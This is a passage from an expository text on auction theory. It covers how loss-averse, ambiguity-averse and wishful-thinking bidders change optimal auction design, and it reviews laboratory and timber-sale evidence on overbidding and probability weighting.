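Her value enters this formula only through θg(Q), so the envelope formula becomes

V′(θ) = g(Q(θ)),

whatever the payments are. Under dual utility the slope could be higher, because compensation could make losing the better outcome. Here money cannot change the fact that having the object is better than not having it. Payoff equivalence therefore holds for all mechanisms. Revenue equivalence holds only for what Eisenhuth calls perceived payments, T + μD. If bidders are loss averse over the object but not over money, μ is zero and actual revenue is equivalent too.

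In the running example, let κ = μ = 1. A bidder's payoff in the standard auctions is θ³/3, the same as with φ(p) = p² (which is equivalent to loss aversion over the total payoff with κ = 1), but the revenues are very different.

| Mechanism, no reserve | Loss aversion over total payoff | Over object and money separately |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.444 | 0.282 |
| Second-price | 0.333 | 0.206 |
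| All-pay | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Full insurance | 0.500 | 0.167 |

Even second-price bids change in the last column, because a bidder's own bid affects what she expects to get and so what she can lose. A bidder with a value of 0.4 bids only 0.18, while one with a value of 0.8 bids 0.85.

(Eisenhuth also concludes that the all-pay auction earns more than the first-price auction when bidders have dual utility. His proof gives winning more weight than its probability, which makes the bidders risk-seeking. For risk-averse bidders the ranking is the reverse, as shown earlier.)

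### Why the all-pay auction is optimal

Integrating by parts as Myerson did, Eisenhuth finds that the seller's revenue from one bidder is

∫₀¹ [ψ(θ)g(Q(θ)) − μD(θ)] f(θ) dθ − V(0).

The seller should make D zero by charging each bidder a sum that does not depend on whether she wins. If ψ is increasing and κ is at most 1, he should award the object to the bidder with the highest value, provided it is above Myerson's usual cutoff. An all-pay auction with a minimum bid does both. In the running example, the minimum bid is 1/8, bidders with values of at least 1/2 take part, and revenue is 0.354. The seller would earn 0.417 from risk-neutral bidders and 0.503 from bidders who are loss averse over their total payoff.

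If a bidder is loss averse over her total payoff and the seller fully insures her, he earns θQ from her minus the rent she must receive to report her value truthfully. If she is loss averse over the object and money separately, he earns at most θg(Q) minus the same rent. The difference, θ[Q − g(Q)], is what she would pay to remove the risk of not getting the object, a risk that monetary transfers cannot remove.

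Insuring the bidder only adds a second risk, because she feels a difference between what she pays when she wins and when she loses as a possible loss of money. A bidder with a value of 0.8 pays 0.341 in the all-pay auction without a reserve. Full insurance would require her to pay 0.8 more when she wins than when she loses, and for the same payoff she would pay only 0.213 on average. If she cared about her total payoff instead, she would pay 0.469. Eisenhuth's result therefore resembles Maskin and Riley's exception, in which the seller also charges a bidder the same whether she wins or loses.

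If κ is above 1, a small chance of winning is worth less than nothing to a bidder, because she minds the likely disappointment more than she enjoys the chance. Bidders with low values then stay out even if there is no minimum bid. With κ = 2 and two bidders with uniform values, everyone with a value below 1/2 stays out, so the seller's best minimum bid is zero.

Some legal systems treat all-pay auctions as gambling. Eisenhuth suggests holding a first-price auction and then offering each bidder a contract under which she pays a fixed sum instead of her bid. A bidder with a value of 0.8 would bid 0.356 and then accept an offer to pay 0.341 whether she won or lost.

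In a later version, *Reference Dependent Mechanism Design*, Eisenhuth (2012) also covers loss aversion over the total payoff and concludes that a first-price auction with a minimum bid is then optimal. The abstract of the published article, *Reference-dependent mechanism design* (2018), describes the same two forms of loss aversion. The first-price result can hold only if the seller is not allowed to pay losing bidders, because the seller would otherwise earn more by fully insuring the same bidders.

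### Testing the two versions

The two versions rank the first-price and all-pay auctions differently, so comparing revenue can test them. *Auctions with Loss Averse Bidders* (Eisenhuth and Ewers, 2012) did this with 192 participants in Bonn, who bid in groups of three. Half bid for sums of money drawn from between 0 and 300 points, with 100 points worth one euro. The others bid for a cup they could write on with chalk.

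| Object | First-price revenue | All-pay revenue | Zero bids, first-price | Zero bids, all-pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 170 | 152 | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| Cup | 263 | 150 | 8.3% | 39.6% |

The authors expected bidders to treat a money prize as part of one total payoff and a cup as separate. But the first-price auction earned more in both cases, which fits loss aversion over the total payoff. The evidence is stronger for the cup (p = 0.03) than for money (p = 0.08 in a two-sided test). The published version, *Auctions with loss‐averse bidders* (Eisenhuth and Grunewald, 2020), draws the same conclusion.

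The results count against separate loss aversion, but they do not distinguish loss aversion over the total payoff from dual utility with a convex φ, which gives the same ranking. Eisenhuth and Ewers estimate from the auctions for money that losses count 1.42 times as much as gains. With that estimate, the theory predicts average revenues of about 159 and 137 points, both below what the sellers earned. It also predicts that everyone with a positive value bids something in the all-pay auction, though under 2 points for the lowest quarter of values. An earlier comparison by Charles Noussair and Jonathon Silver found higher revenue in the all-pay auction, but their participants started with nearly seven times as much money as those in the first-price experiments they used for comparison.

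### When expectations are already fixed

Eisenhuth assumes that a bidder's expectations adjust to her bid. If she bids more, she expects to win more often, and she takes this into account when choosing her bid. This assumption is reasonable if she learns the result long after bidding. Balzer and Rosato (2025), in *Never say never*, assume instead that she arrives with fixed expectations and can still change her bid. Her plan must then be one that she still wants to follow when she expects to follow it.

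This changes her bidding a great deal. Suppose losses of the object count twice as much as gains, gains count as much as the object's ordinary value, and she is not loss averse over money. If she expects to win with probability Q, a small increase in her chance of winning is worth θ(2 + Q) per unit to her. Under Eisenhuth's assumption with κ = 1, it would be worth only 2θQ. Balzer and Rosato call the increase with Q the attachment effect. A bidder who expects to win has more to lose, so she bids more to avoid disappointment.

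A loss-averse bidder may end up worse off than if she had never heard of the auction. With two bidders, uniform values and the best public reserve, a bidder with a value of 1 is certain to win and pays about 1.50. She cannot avoid this by planning not to bid, because an unexpected win would then be worth 2 to her, so she would bid after all.

A bidder excluded by the reserve does not expect to win, so he feels no attachment to the item. This gives the seller a reason to exclude fewer values than Myerson's seller would. In the example, the seller excludes values below 0.438 instead of 0.5 and earns 0.955. First-price and second-price auctions are revenue equivalent here, so the same cutoff is best in both.

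The seller can do better with a secret, random reserve. He announces the distribution he will draw it from, which gives bidders with low values a tiny chance of meeting it. The reserve is almost always high, so competition hardly weakens, but every bidder now has something to lose. Revenue can come as close as he likes to 1.010. He can also gain by setting a public reserve and sometimes offering the object at a lower price if nobody meets it.

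Balzer and Rosato note that some sellers keep their reserves secret, for example in French timber auctions and in sales of houses in Queensland, but that secret reserves in internet auctions are usually fixed and would look random only to bidders who do not know how the seller chose them. If expectations adjust to the bid, the advantage of a secret, random reserve disappears, and the best reserve is public and fixed. Whether expectations adjust therefore matters as much to a seller as whether bidders are loss averse.

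### Ambiguity about rivals' values

Almost all the bidders considered so far know the distribution F of their rivals' values. A bidder who does not know it faces ambiguity. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, people can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, or from one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on, so no single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain their choices.

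In Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maxmin model, an ambiguity-averse person considers a set of possible distributions. She values each option at its lowest expected payoff across the set and picks the option with the highest value. In *Optimal auctions with ambiguity*, Bose, Ozdenoren and Pape (2006) apply the model to two bidders who are otherwise risk-neutral.

Full insurance is optimal if the bidders consider every distribution that the seller considers possible. The proof closely follows the one for constant risk aversion, but uses a worst distribution instead of a pessimistic weighting function. If the seller knows F, the extra payment he collects for insuring a bidder averages zero under the distribution she fears most, and at least zero under any other she considers, including F.

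The insurance protects bidders only against uncertainty about rivals' values. If the seller tosses a coin with known odds, these bidders judge it by their average payoff, so they would pay nothing to avoid the risk.

Under full insurance, the slope V′(θ) can again lie anywhere between the bidder's lowest and highest probabilities of winning across the distributions in her set, so revenue equivalence fails. Wolitzky (2016), in *Mechanism design with maxmin agents*, derives an inequality version of the envelope formula for maxmin agents more generally and applies it to trade between a buyer and a seller.

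### Why the random region disappears

Bose and colleagues solve the case of ε-contamination, in which bidders have the same preferences as the buyers who faced a falling list of prices in an earlier section. A bidder gives weight ε to whatever distribution is worst for her, so if she wins 1 with probability p under F, this chance is worth

g(p) = (1 − ε)p for p below 1, and g(1) = 1.

With this g, the slope V′(θ) under full insurance lies between (1 − ε)Q and (1 − ε)Q + ε.

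The earlier theorem gave two cutoffs, L and H, between which the seller randomised because g′(Q) rose with Q. Here g′ is 1 − ε at every probability below 1. Revenue is therefore linear in Q, as it was for Myerson, and the seller either wants to sell to a bidder as often as he can or not at all. Both cutoffs lie where

θ − (1 − ε)(1 − F(θ))/f(θ) = 0,

and above that value the highest bidder wins. The jump at 1 does not matter with two bidders, since only a bidder with the highest possible value is certain to win. For uniform values, the results are as follows.

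| ε | Best cutoff | Optimal revenue | First-price or second-price, reserve of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| 0.1 | 0.474 | 0.434 | 0.417 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.519 | 0.417 |

More ambiguity helps the seller and also makes a sale more likely. At ε = 1 he excludes nobody and takes the whole surplus of 2/3. None of this gain is available in the standard auctions. A first-price bidder multiplies the payoff from every bid that might lose by the same factor, 1 − ε, so she bids as if she were risk-neutral. (This requires a bidder with a value of 1 to bid above the others' range, since otherwise they could make sure of winning too cheaply.)

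The seller can implement the optimum with the Santa Claus auction, multiplying the gifts by 1 − ε. When ε is 0.1, a bidder with a value of 0.8 receives 0.187 whether she wins or loses, and pays her bid of 0.8 if she wins. Bose and colleagues observe that auctions like this are rare and call this a puzzle. One explanation they suggest is that the maxmin model overstates how strongly people respond to ambiguity.

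If the seller is unsure about F and the bidders are not, the bidders insure the seller instead. Each bidder can pay her usual expected payment, minus her rival's expected payment, plus a constant. The expected payments cancel in the total, so the seller's revenue is always the same. In the running example with risk-neutral bidders, he can collect exactly 5/12 even when he keeps the object.

### Wishful thinking

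A wishful thinker considers an outcome more likely because she wants it to happen. In an experiment by Guy Mayraz, participants playing farmers and bakers saw the same data on wheat prices, but their forecasts leaned towards the prices that suited them. In *Selling to Wishful Thinkers*, Chan and Kovach (2023) study bidders who think this way about their rivals' values. Which rival values favour a bidder most depends on the auction rules, so the seller influences bidders' beliefs when he chooses the rules.

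In the simpler of their two models, a bidder gives weight 1 − δ to the true distribution and weight δ to the best case, so she is the mirror image of a bidder with ε-contamination. Her slope is

V′(θ) = (1 − δ)Q(θ) + δQ̄(θ),

where Q̄(θ) is her probability of winning in the best case. In first-price and second-price auctions the best case is a win, so Q̄ is 1 and both formats give her the same payoff. With δ = 0.1, a bidder with a value of 0.8 thinks that either auction is worth 0.368 to her, compared with 0.32 for an unbiased bidder.

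Revenue equivalence still fails. In the second-price auction she bids her value, since Vickrey's argument does not depend on beliefs. In the first-price auction she overestimates her chance of winning with a low bid, and so bids less. For two bidders with uniform values, the first-price bid is

(1 − δ)θ² / (2[δ + (1 − δ)θ]).

With δ = 0.1, a bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.351 in the first-price auction instead of 0.4. The first-price auction earns 0.287, while the second-price auction still earns 0.333. Chan and Kovach give the first-price bid as θ/2 − δ/(1 − δ), or zero if that is negative, but this formula does not satisfy the condition for a best bid in their example.

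Full insurance does not work for these bidders. If a bidder is equally well off winning and losing, a small lie in either direction makes one outcome slightly better than the other, and she gives that outcome extra weight. Her payoff therefore has a downward-pointing kink at the truth, so at least one of the two lies always makes her better off.

Like the prospect-theory buyers of the previous section, wishful bidders would accept unfair bets of any size, so the seller could earn unlimited revenue from bets on rivals' values. Chan and Kovach therefore forbid him to pay bidders. The most he can earn from one bidder is then

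∫₀¹ [Q(θ) + (δ/(1 − δ))Q̄(θ)] ψ(θ)f(θ) dθ.

The seller should use Myerson's allocation and give every bidder with a positive virtual value the object free in her best case, charging her only in other cases. Chan and Kovach call this a variant of Riley and Samuelson's "sad loser" auction. For two bidders with uniform values, revenue is 5/12 + δ/(2(1 − δ)), which is 0.472 when δ is 0.1.

The seller can earn this much by holding a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 and selling each bidder a side bet. The bidder gets the object free if her rival bids zero, and otherwise pays δ/(2(1 − δ)), about 0.056 here. Bidders with values above 1/2 accept. A rival's value is exactly zero with probability zero, so the seller collects the money and never has to give the object away free.

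All of the extra revenue therefore comes from bets on something that never happens. Bidders in the model buy these bets because they give the best case weight δ, however unlikely it is. Real bidders seem less likely to keep paying for them, and the seller has to know δ to price them.

In the second model, which is more gradual, a bidder reweights each possible outcome by an increasing function of how much she likes it, so a very unlikely win no longer gets a fixed weight. She still prefers more spread-out outcomes with the same average. Chan and Kovach find that if bidders can pay large sums and those with higher values win more often, the optimal payments are as spread out as possible, so for each combination of reports, a bidder pays either nothing or her entire budget.

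## Evidence from experiments and auction data

A seller who compensates losing bidders relies on them to give a chance of winning less weight than its probability. Overbidding is the usual evidence that they do. Turocy and Cason (2015), in *Bidding in first-price and second-price interdependent-values auctions*, note that most laboratory experiments over thirty years found bids above the risk-neutral equilibrium. In their own two-bidder experiment with private values, the first-price auction earned far more than risk-neutral bidders would have paid, and the bidder with the higher value won more than 90% of the time. A convex φ predicts both results, but so does expected utility with a concave u. (Second-price revenue was also slightly too high, which no φ can explain, because bidding one's value is best whatever φ is.)

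### Why first-price bids cannot settle the matter

Suppose a bidder with value θ wins with probability p(b) if she bids b. With φ(p) = p^α, she chooses the bid that maximises

p(b)^α · (θ − b).

Raising this to the power 1/α does not change which bid is best, and it gives

p(b) · (θ − b)^(1/α).

This is the expected utility of a bidder with u(x) = x^(1/α). The two bidders therefore respond in the same way to any rivals and have the same equilibrium bids for every distribution of values. The running example's φ(p) = p² corresponds to u(x) = √x.

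The two kinds of bidder would respond very differently to insurance. In the running example, the first-price auction earns 0.444 from either kind. If the seller fully insures the bidders and always sells to the one with the higher value, he can earn 0.500 from bidders with φ(p) = p² but only 0.333 from those with square-root utility. So a seller who has seen only first-price bids cannot tell whether insurance would raise his revenue by an eighth or lower it by a quarter.

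### Overbidding in the laboratory

In *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) tested whether people overbid because it costs them little. Two bidders competed in a first-price auction. In one treatment, each bidder's value was equally likely to be 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 11 dollars, and bids were whole dollars. In equilibrium, risk-neutral bidders would bid 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 dollars respectively. A second treatment had the same equilibrium bids but higher values, chosen so that overbidding would cost less. Participants overbid in both treatments, and more often in the second.

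For a bidder with a value of 8 in the first treatment, whose rival follows the risk-neutral equilibrium, the options are as follows.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Worth if risk-neutral | Worth if φ(p) = p² | Expected utility if u(x) = √x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.583 | 2.92 | 1.70 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.917 | 2.75 | 2.52 | 1.59 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

The last two columns rank the bids in the same order, and both favour a bid of 5.

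Goeree and colleagues fitted models in which bidders make random mistakes, but make costly ones less often. According to Kagel and Levin's survey of auction experiments, *Auctions* (2008), the best-fitting model with risk aversion had close to square-root utility in both treatments. A model with probability weighting fitted equally well but used one more parameter. The estimated weighting function did not have an inverse-S shape, and Goeree and colleagues called it essentially equivalent to risk aversion. A model in which bidders simply enjoy winning fitted significantly worse.

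Bidders might also be wrong about their chances. Someone who knows she will win with probability 0.8 but gives this a weight of 0.64 bids like someone who believes the probability is 0.64. Armantier and Treich (2006), in *Overbidding in Independant Private-Values Auctions and Misperception of Probabilities*, distinguished these two cases by asking 80 participants in almost the same auction to predict their chances of winning with various bids. The more accurate member of each pair won 4 dollars.

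Participants underestimated their chances of winning and overbid. In half the sessions, Armantier and Treich showed them after each round how their predictions compared with the true probabilities. These participants learned to predict accurately, and their overbidding almost disappeared. In the last three rounds, they earned 99% of the risk-neutral equilibrium profit, compared with 72% for participants without this feedback.

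This is awkward for a theory that treats φ as a fixed preference, because information about the true odds should not change a preference. Some risk aversion remained, but Armantier and Treich's estimate of relative risk aversion fell from 0.6 to 0.2 once they allowed for stated beliefs and differences between participants. In terms of power weighting, α falls from 2.5 to 1.25. With two bidders and uniform values, this would reduce the seller's gain from fully insuring bidders from 13% to 6%, compared with a first-price auction without a reserve.

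Other experiments in Kagel and Levin's survey also point to mistaken beliefs. Dorsey and Razzolini had people bid against three computerised rivals and also choose between equivalent lotteries. On average, bids matched lottery choices for the lower three quarters of values, but at higher values people bid more than their lottery choices implied. The gap disappeared when bidders saw their chances of winning. Isaac and James compared bidders' apparent risk aversion with a separate measure based on similarly risky choices. Bidders who looked more risk-averse in the auction tended to look less so by the other measure.

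### Capping a rival's bids

Keskin concludes that inverse-S weighting explains overbidding only in part, because it makes bidders with low values underbid. Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker (2022), in *Separating probability weighting and risk aversion in first-price auctions*, found a way to distinguish such weighting from risk aversion. Each of 208 online participants bid for an item against a computer whose bid was uniformly distributed between 100 and a known ceiling. The ceiling was 300 in one auction and either 400 or 500 in the other. Participants stated a bid for each of six values between 226 and 500.

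With a value of 500, the best bids are as follows. The inverse-S function is the earlier φ(p) = 2p − 3p² + 2p³.

| Bidder | Ceiling of 300 | Ceiling of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 300 | 300 |
| φ(p) = p² or u(x) = √x | 300 | 367 |
| Inverse-S φ | 300 | 239 |

A risk-averse bidder would bid 367 unless the ceiling is lower, since she need not bid above it. An inverse-S bidder will pay a lot to turn a likely win into a certain one. When the ceiling is 500, a bid of 300 wins only half the time, and her probability weighting function φ is fairly flat around one half, so she bids less.

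Averaged over the six values, the pairs of bids divide as follows.

| Bid with the low ceiling | Share of pairs | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| About 300, and below the bid with the high ceiling | 11% | Risk aversion |
| Up to about 300, and above the bid with the high ceiling | 17% | Inverse-S weighting |
| The same as with the high ceiling | 30% | Risk neutrality |
| Below 300, and below the bid with the high ceiling | 39% | None of these |
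| Above 300 | 4% | None of these |

Equal bids are also consistent with risk aversion if both are below 300, as they often are when values are low. At a value of 500, where the difference should be easiest to see, 30% of pairs fit risk aversion and 7% fit inverse-S weighting.

Haruvy and colleagues also classified participants, allowing two violations in six pairs. Risk aversion fit 43 people and inverse-S weighting fit 65, with 21 counted in both groups. Another 19 ignored the ceiling, and 102 fit none of the patterns. Most of these still bid consistently more for higher values, so they were not bidding at random. Haruvy and colleagues suggest that the low ceiling may have acted as an anchor that pulled their bids down.

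The experiment cannot distinguish a convex power function from concave utility, since both predict the bids in the second row of the first table. The stakes were also very small. Winning an item worth 500 with a bid of 300 earned 20 cents, which gave participants little reason to think hard.

### Regret instead of risk aversion

Pezanis-Christou and Wu (2018), in *A non-game-theoretic approach to bidding in first-price and all-pay auctions*, drop the assumption that bidders maximise anything. In their impulse-balance model, a bidder compares her bid x with the highest rival value y. She expects to regret bidding too little if y is between x and θ, and too much if y is below x. She chooses the bid at which the two expected regrets balance, giving the second a weight of λ. With one rival and uniform values, this means

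(θ − x)²/2 = λx²/2, so x = θ/(1 + √λ).

If λ is 1, the bid is θ/2, as in the risk-neutral equilibrium. If λ is 1/4, the bid is 2θ/3, as in the running example, so a third theory fits the same first-price bids.

The theories differ in the all-pay auction, where a bidder can also regret having paid after losing. Pezanis-Christou and Wu compared them using data from two earlier experiments. In treatments with two bidders, the regret model fitted better than power weighting for 72% of participants when bidders learned only whether they had won, and for 84% when losers also learned the winning bid. With six bidders, it fitted better for 79%. These comparisons do not rule out weighting functions of other shapes.

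Their estimates of α for power weighting raise a more general problem.

| Experiment | Estimated α |
|---|---|
| One-shot first-price, two human bidders | 2.1 to 2.2 |
| One-shot first-price, four bidders, same study | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| Repeated first-price, two bidders, losers learn the winning bid | 1.37 |
| Same, but bidders learn all bids | 0.97 |
| Repeated first-price, four bidders, losers learn the winning bid | 2.54 |
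| Same, but bidders learn all bids | 1.71 |
| All-pay, two bidders | 1.5 |
| All-pay, six bidders | 0.48 |

If α described a stable preference, it should not depend so much on the number of rivals. Nor should it depend on what bidders learn after the auction, since that does not change the lottery they face. Regret could explain this, because a loser who learns the winning bid can see that she could have won at a profit, while the winner does not learn how much less she could have paid. A seller who runs repeated auctions may therefore raise bids by choosing what to announce, without compensating anyone.

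### Timber sales

Laboratory results may not carry over to other auctions. Ratan (2010) shows in *Essays in Behavioral Economics* that loss aversion can explain overbidding for the money prizes used in most experiments, but can have quite different effects when people bid for goods. Data from real auctions avoid this problem, but researchers cannot observe the bidders' values. The first-price bids in the running example, for instance, could equally come from risk-neutral bidders with values up to 4/3.

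Li, Lu and O'Keefe (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of an Auction Model with Dual Risk-Averse Bidders*, solve this problem by comparing auctions with different numbers of bidders. If an extra rival does not change the distribution of values, they can infer φ from how much bids rise. With uniform values and φ(p) = p^α, going from two bidders to three raises every bid by a fraction 1/(2α + 1). The increase is a third if bidders are risk-neutral (α = 1) and a fifth if α = 2, because risk-averse bidders already bid close to their values.

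Li and colleagues applied the method to sealed-bid sales of timber by the US Forest Service in its Southern Region between 1982 and 1990. The sales were open only to firms with fewer than 500 employees; 145 had two bidders and 114 had three. They allowed for differences between tracts, including differences not recorded in the data, and assumed that φ is a power function.

The estimate of α was 0.809, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.537 to 0.865. This makes the firms mildly risk-seeking. A bidder with this α values a 50% chance of winning 1,000 dollars at 571 dollars. In simulations with samples of about this size, the method tended to overestimate α, so the firms may have been more risk-seeking than the estimate suggests.

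A seller who keeps to the first-price auction and wrongly assumes risk neutrality would set the reserve about 2% too low and lose well under 1% of his expected gain. The choice of auction matters more. With two bidders, uniform values and α = 0.809, the first-price auction would earn 0.298 and the second-price auction 0.333, the reverse of the ranking for risk-averse bidders. Full insurance would be impossible, because no payments make it incentive compatible when φ is concave.

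One estimate of this kind is not enough to reject risk aversion. If a third bidder tends to enter when a tract is better than its appraisal suggests, bids rise by more than the extra competition warrants, which looks like risk-seeking under this method. A power function also cannot have an inverse-S shape, so the estimate cannot show whether firms overweight only small chances. Earlier studies of timber sales assumed expected utility and reached different conclusions. Lu and Perrigne found risk aversion by comparing sealed-bid with ascending auctions, and Campo and colleagues found it using sealed bids alone. Grundl and Zhu used the same set of small-business sales as Li and colleagues, and found that the evidence for risk aversion weakened considerably once they allowed for unobserved differences between tracts.

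More direct evidence that some firms use a convex φ comes from how they measure risk. Li and colleagues point out that traders and insurers use conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome in, say, the worst 5% of cases. This is dual utility with a φ that is zero up to 0.95 and then rises linearly to 1. But firms that report their risks this way may not use the same measure when they bid.

### Insurance choices

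Households' insurance choices provide some of the best evidence outside the laboratory for probability weighting. In 2013 Levon Barseghyan and colleagues used deductible choices to estimate how much of households' risk aversion comes from concave utility and how much from distorted probabilities. They found that households substantially overweight the probability of a claim. As in auctions, however, the choices alone do not show whether this overweighting reflects a preference or a mistaken belief about the probability.

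This supports dual or rank-dependent utility against ordinary expected utility, but is weak evidence on whether φ is convex. A 5% chance of a loss has a weight of 1 − 0.95², or 9.8%, under φ(p) = p² and 9.3% under the inverse-S function above, so households with either function would buy much the same insurance. But a 5% chance of a gain has a weight of 0.25% under φ(p) = p² and 9.3% under the inverse-S function. A seller with many bidders needs to know how they weight small chances of winning, which insurance choices do not reveal.

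### Why few sellers compensate losers

If bidders have a convex φ, sellers who don't compensate losers earn less than they could. Few sellers compensate losers, possibly because bidders don't have a convex φ, but there are also practical obstacles to doing so.

In the running example, if the seller always sells to the bidder with the higher value, the winner's payment more than covers the loser's compensation, so the seller's budget is not a serious obstacle. The winner's budget may be a problem, since a bidder with a value of 0.8 has to pay 0.629 instead of 0.533. Bidders also have to trust the seller to pay people who bought nothing and, in some versions, to keep the object when he could sell it. The law may also be an obstacle, because a mechanism that pays losers after a random draw could count as gambling, as all-pay auctions do in some places.

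Compensating losers also attracts people who do not want the object. With three bidders, uniform values and φ(p) = p², the optimal mechanism gives a bidder whose value is 0.8 a net gain of 0.066 whether she wins or loses. If another bidder is her friend and reports slightly less than she does, he is sure to lose and receives almost as much, whereas he would receive nothing in a second-price auction.

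Uncertainty about φ is a weaker explanation than it seems. Suppose the seller sets the compensation for two bidders by assuming φ(p) = p², but both are risk-neutral. They then bid below their values, but the bidder with the higher value still wins. By revenue equivalence, the seller earns 1/3, as in any standard auction without a reserve. The seller faces a greater risk if the bidders differ, because the object may then go to the one with the lower value.

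Premium auctions show that paying losers is feasible. In a common version, the price rises until two bidders remain, who then compete against each other. Both receive a premium that depends on how far the runner-up pushes the price above the level at which the last of the other bidders withdrew. This insures bidders poorly against losing, because the winner also receives a premium and those who withdrew earlier receive nothing.

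Besides encouraging weak bidders to compete, the premium can undermine a cartel, since an outsider can profit by bidding up the price even without expecting to win. But a bidder who pursues the premium risks having to pay more than the item is worth to her. Audrey Hu, Theo Offerman and Liang Zou showed in 2011 that the seller's expected revenue in a premium auction rises with bidders' tolerance for risk, whereas in the full-insurance auction it rises with their risk aversion.
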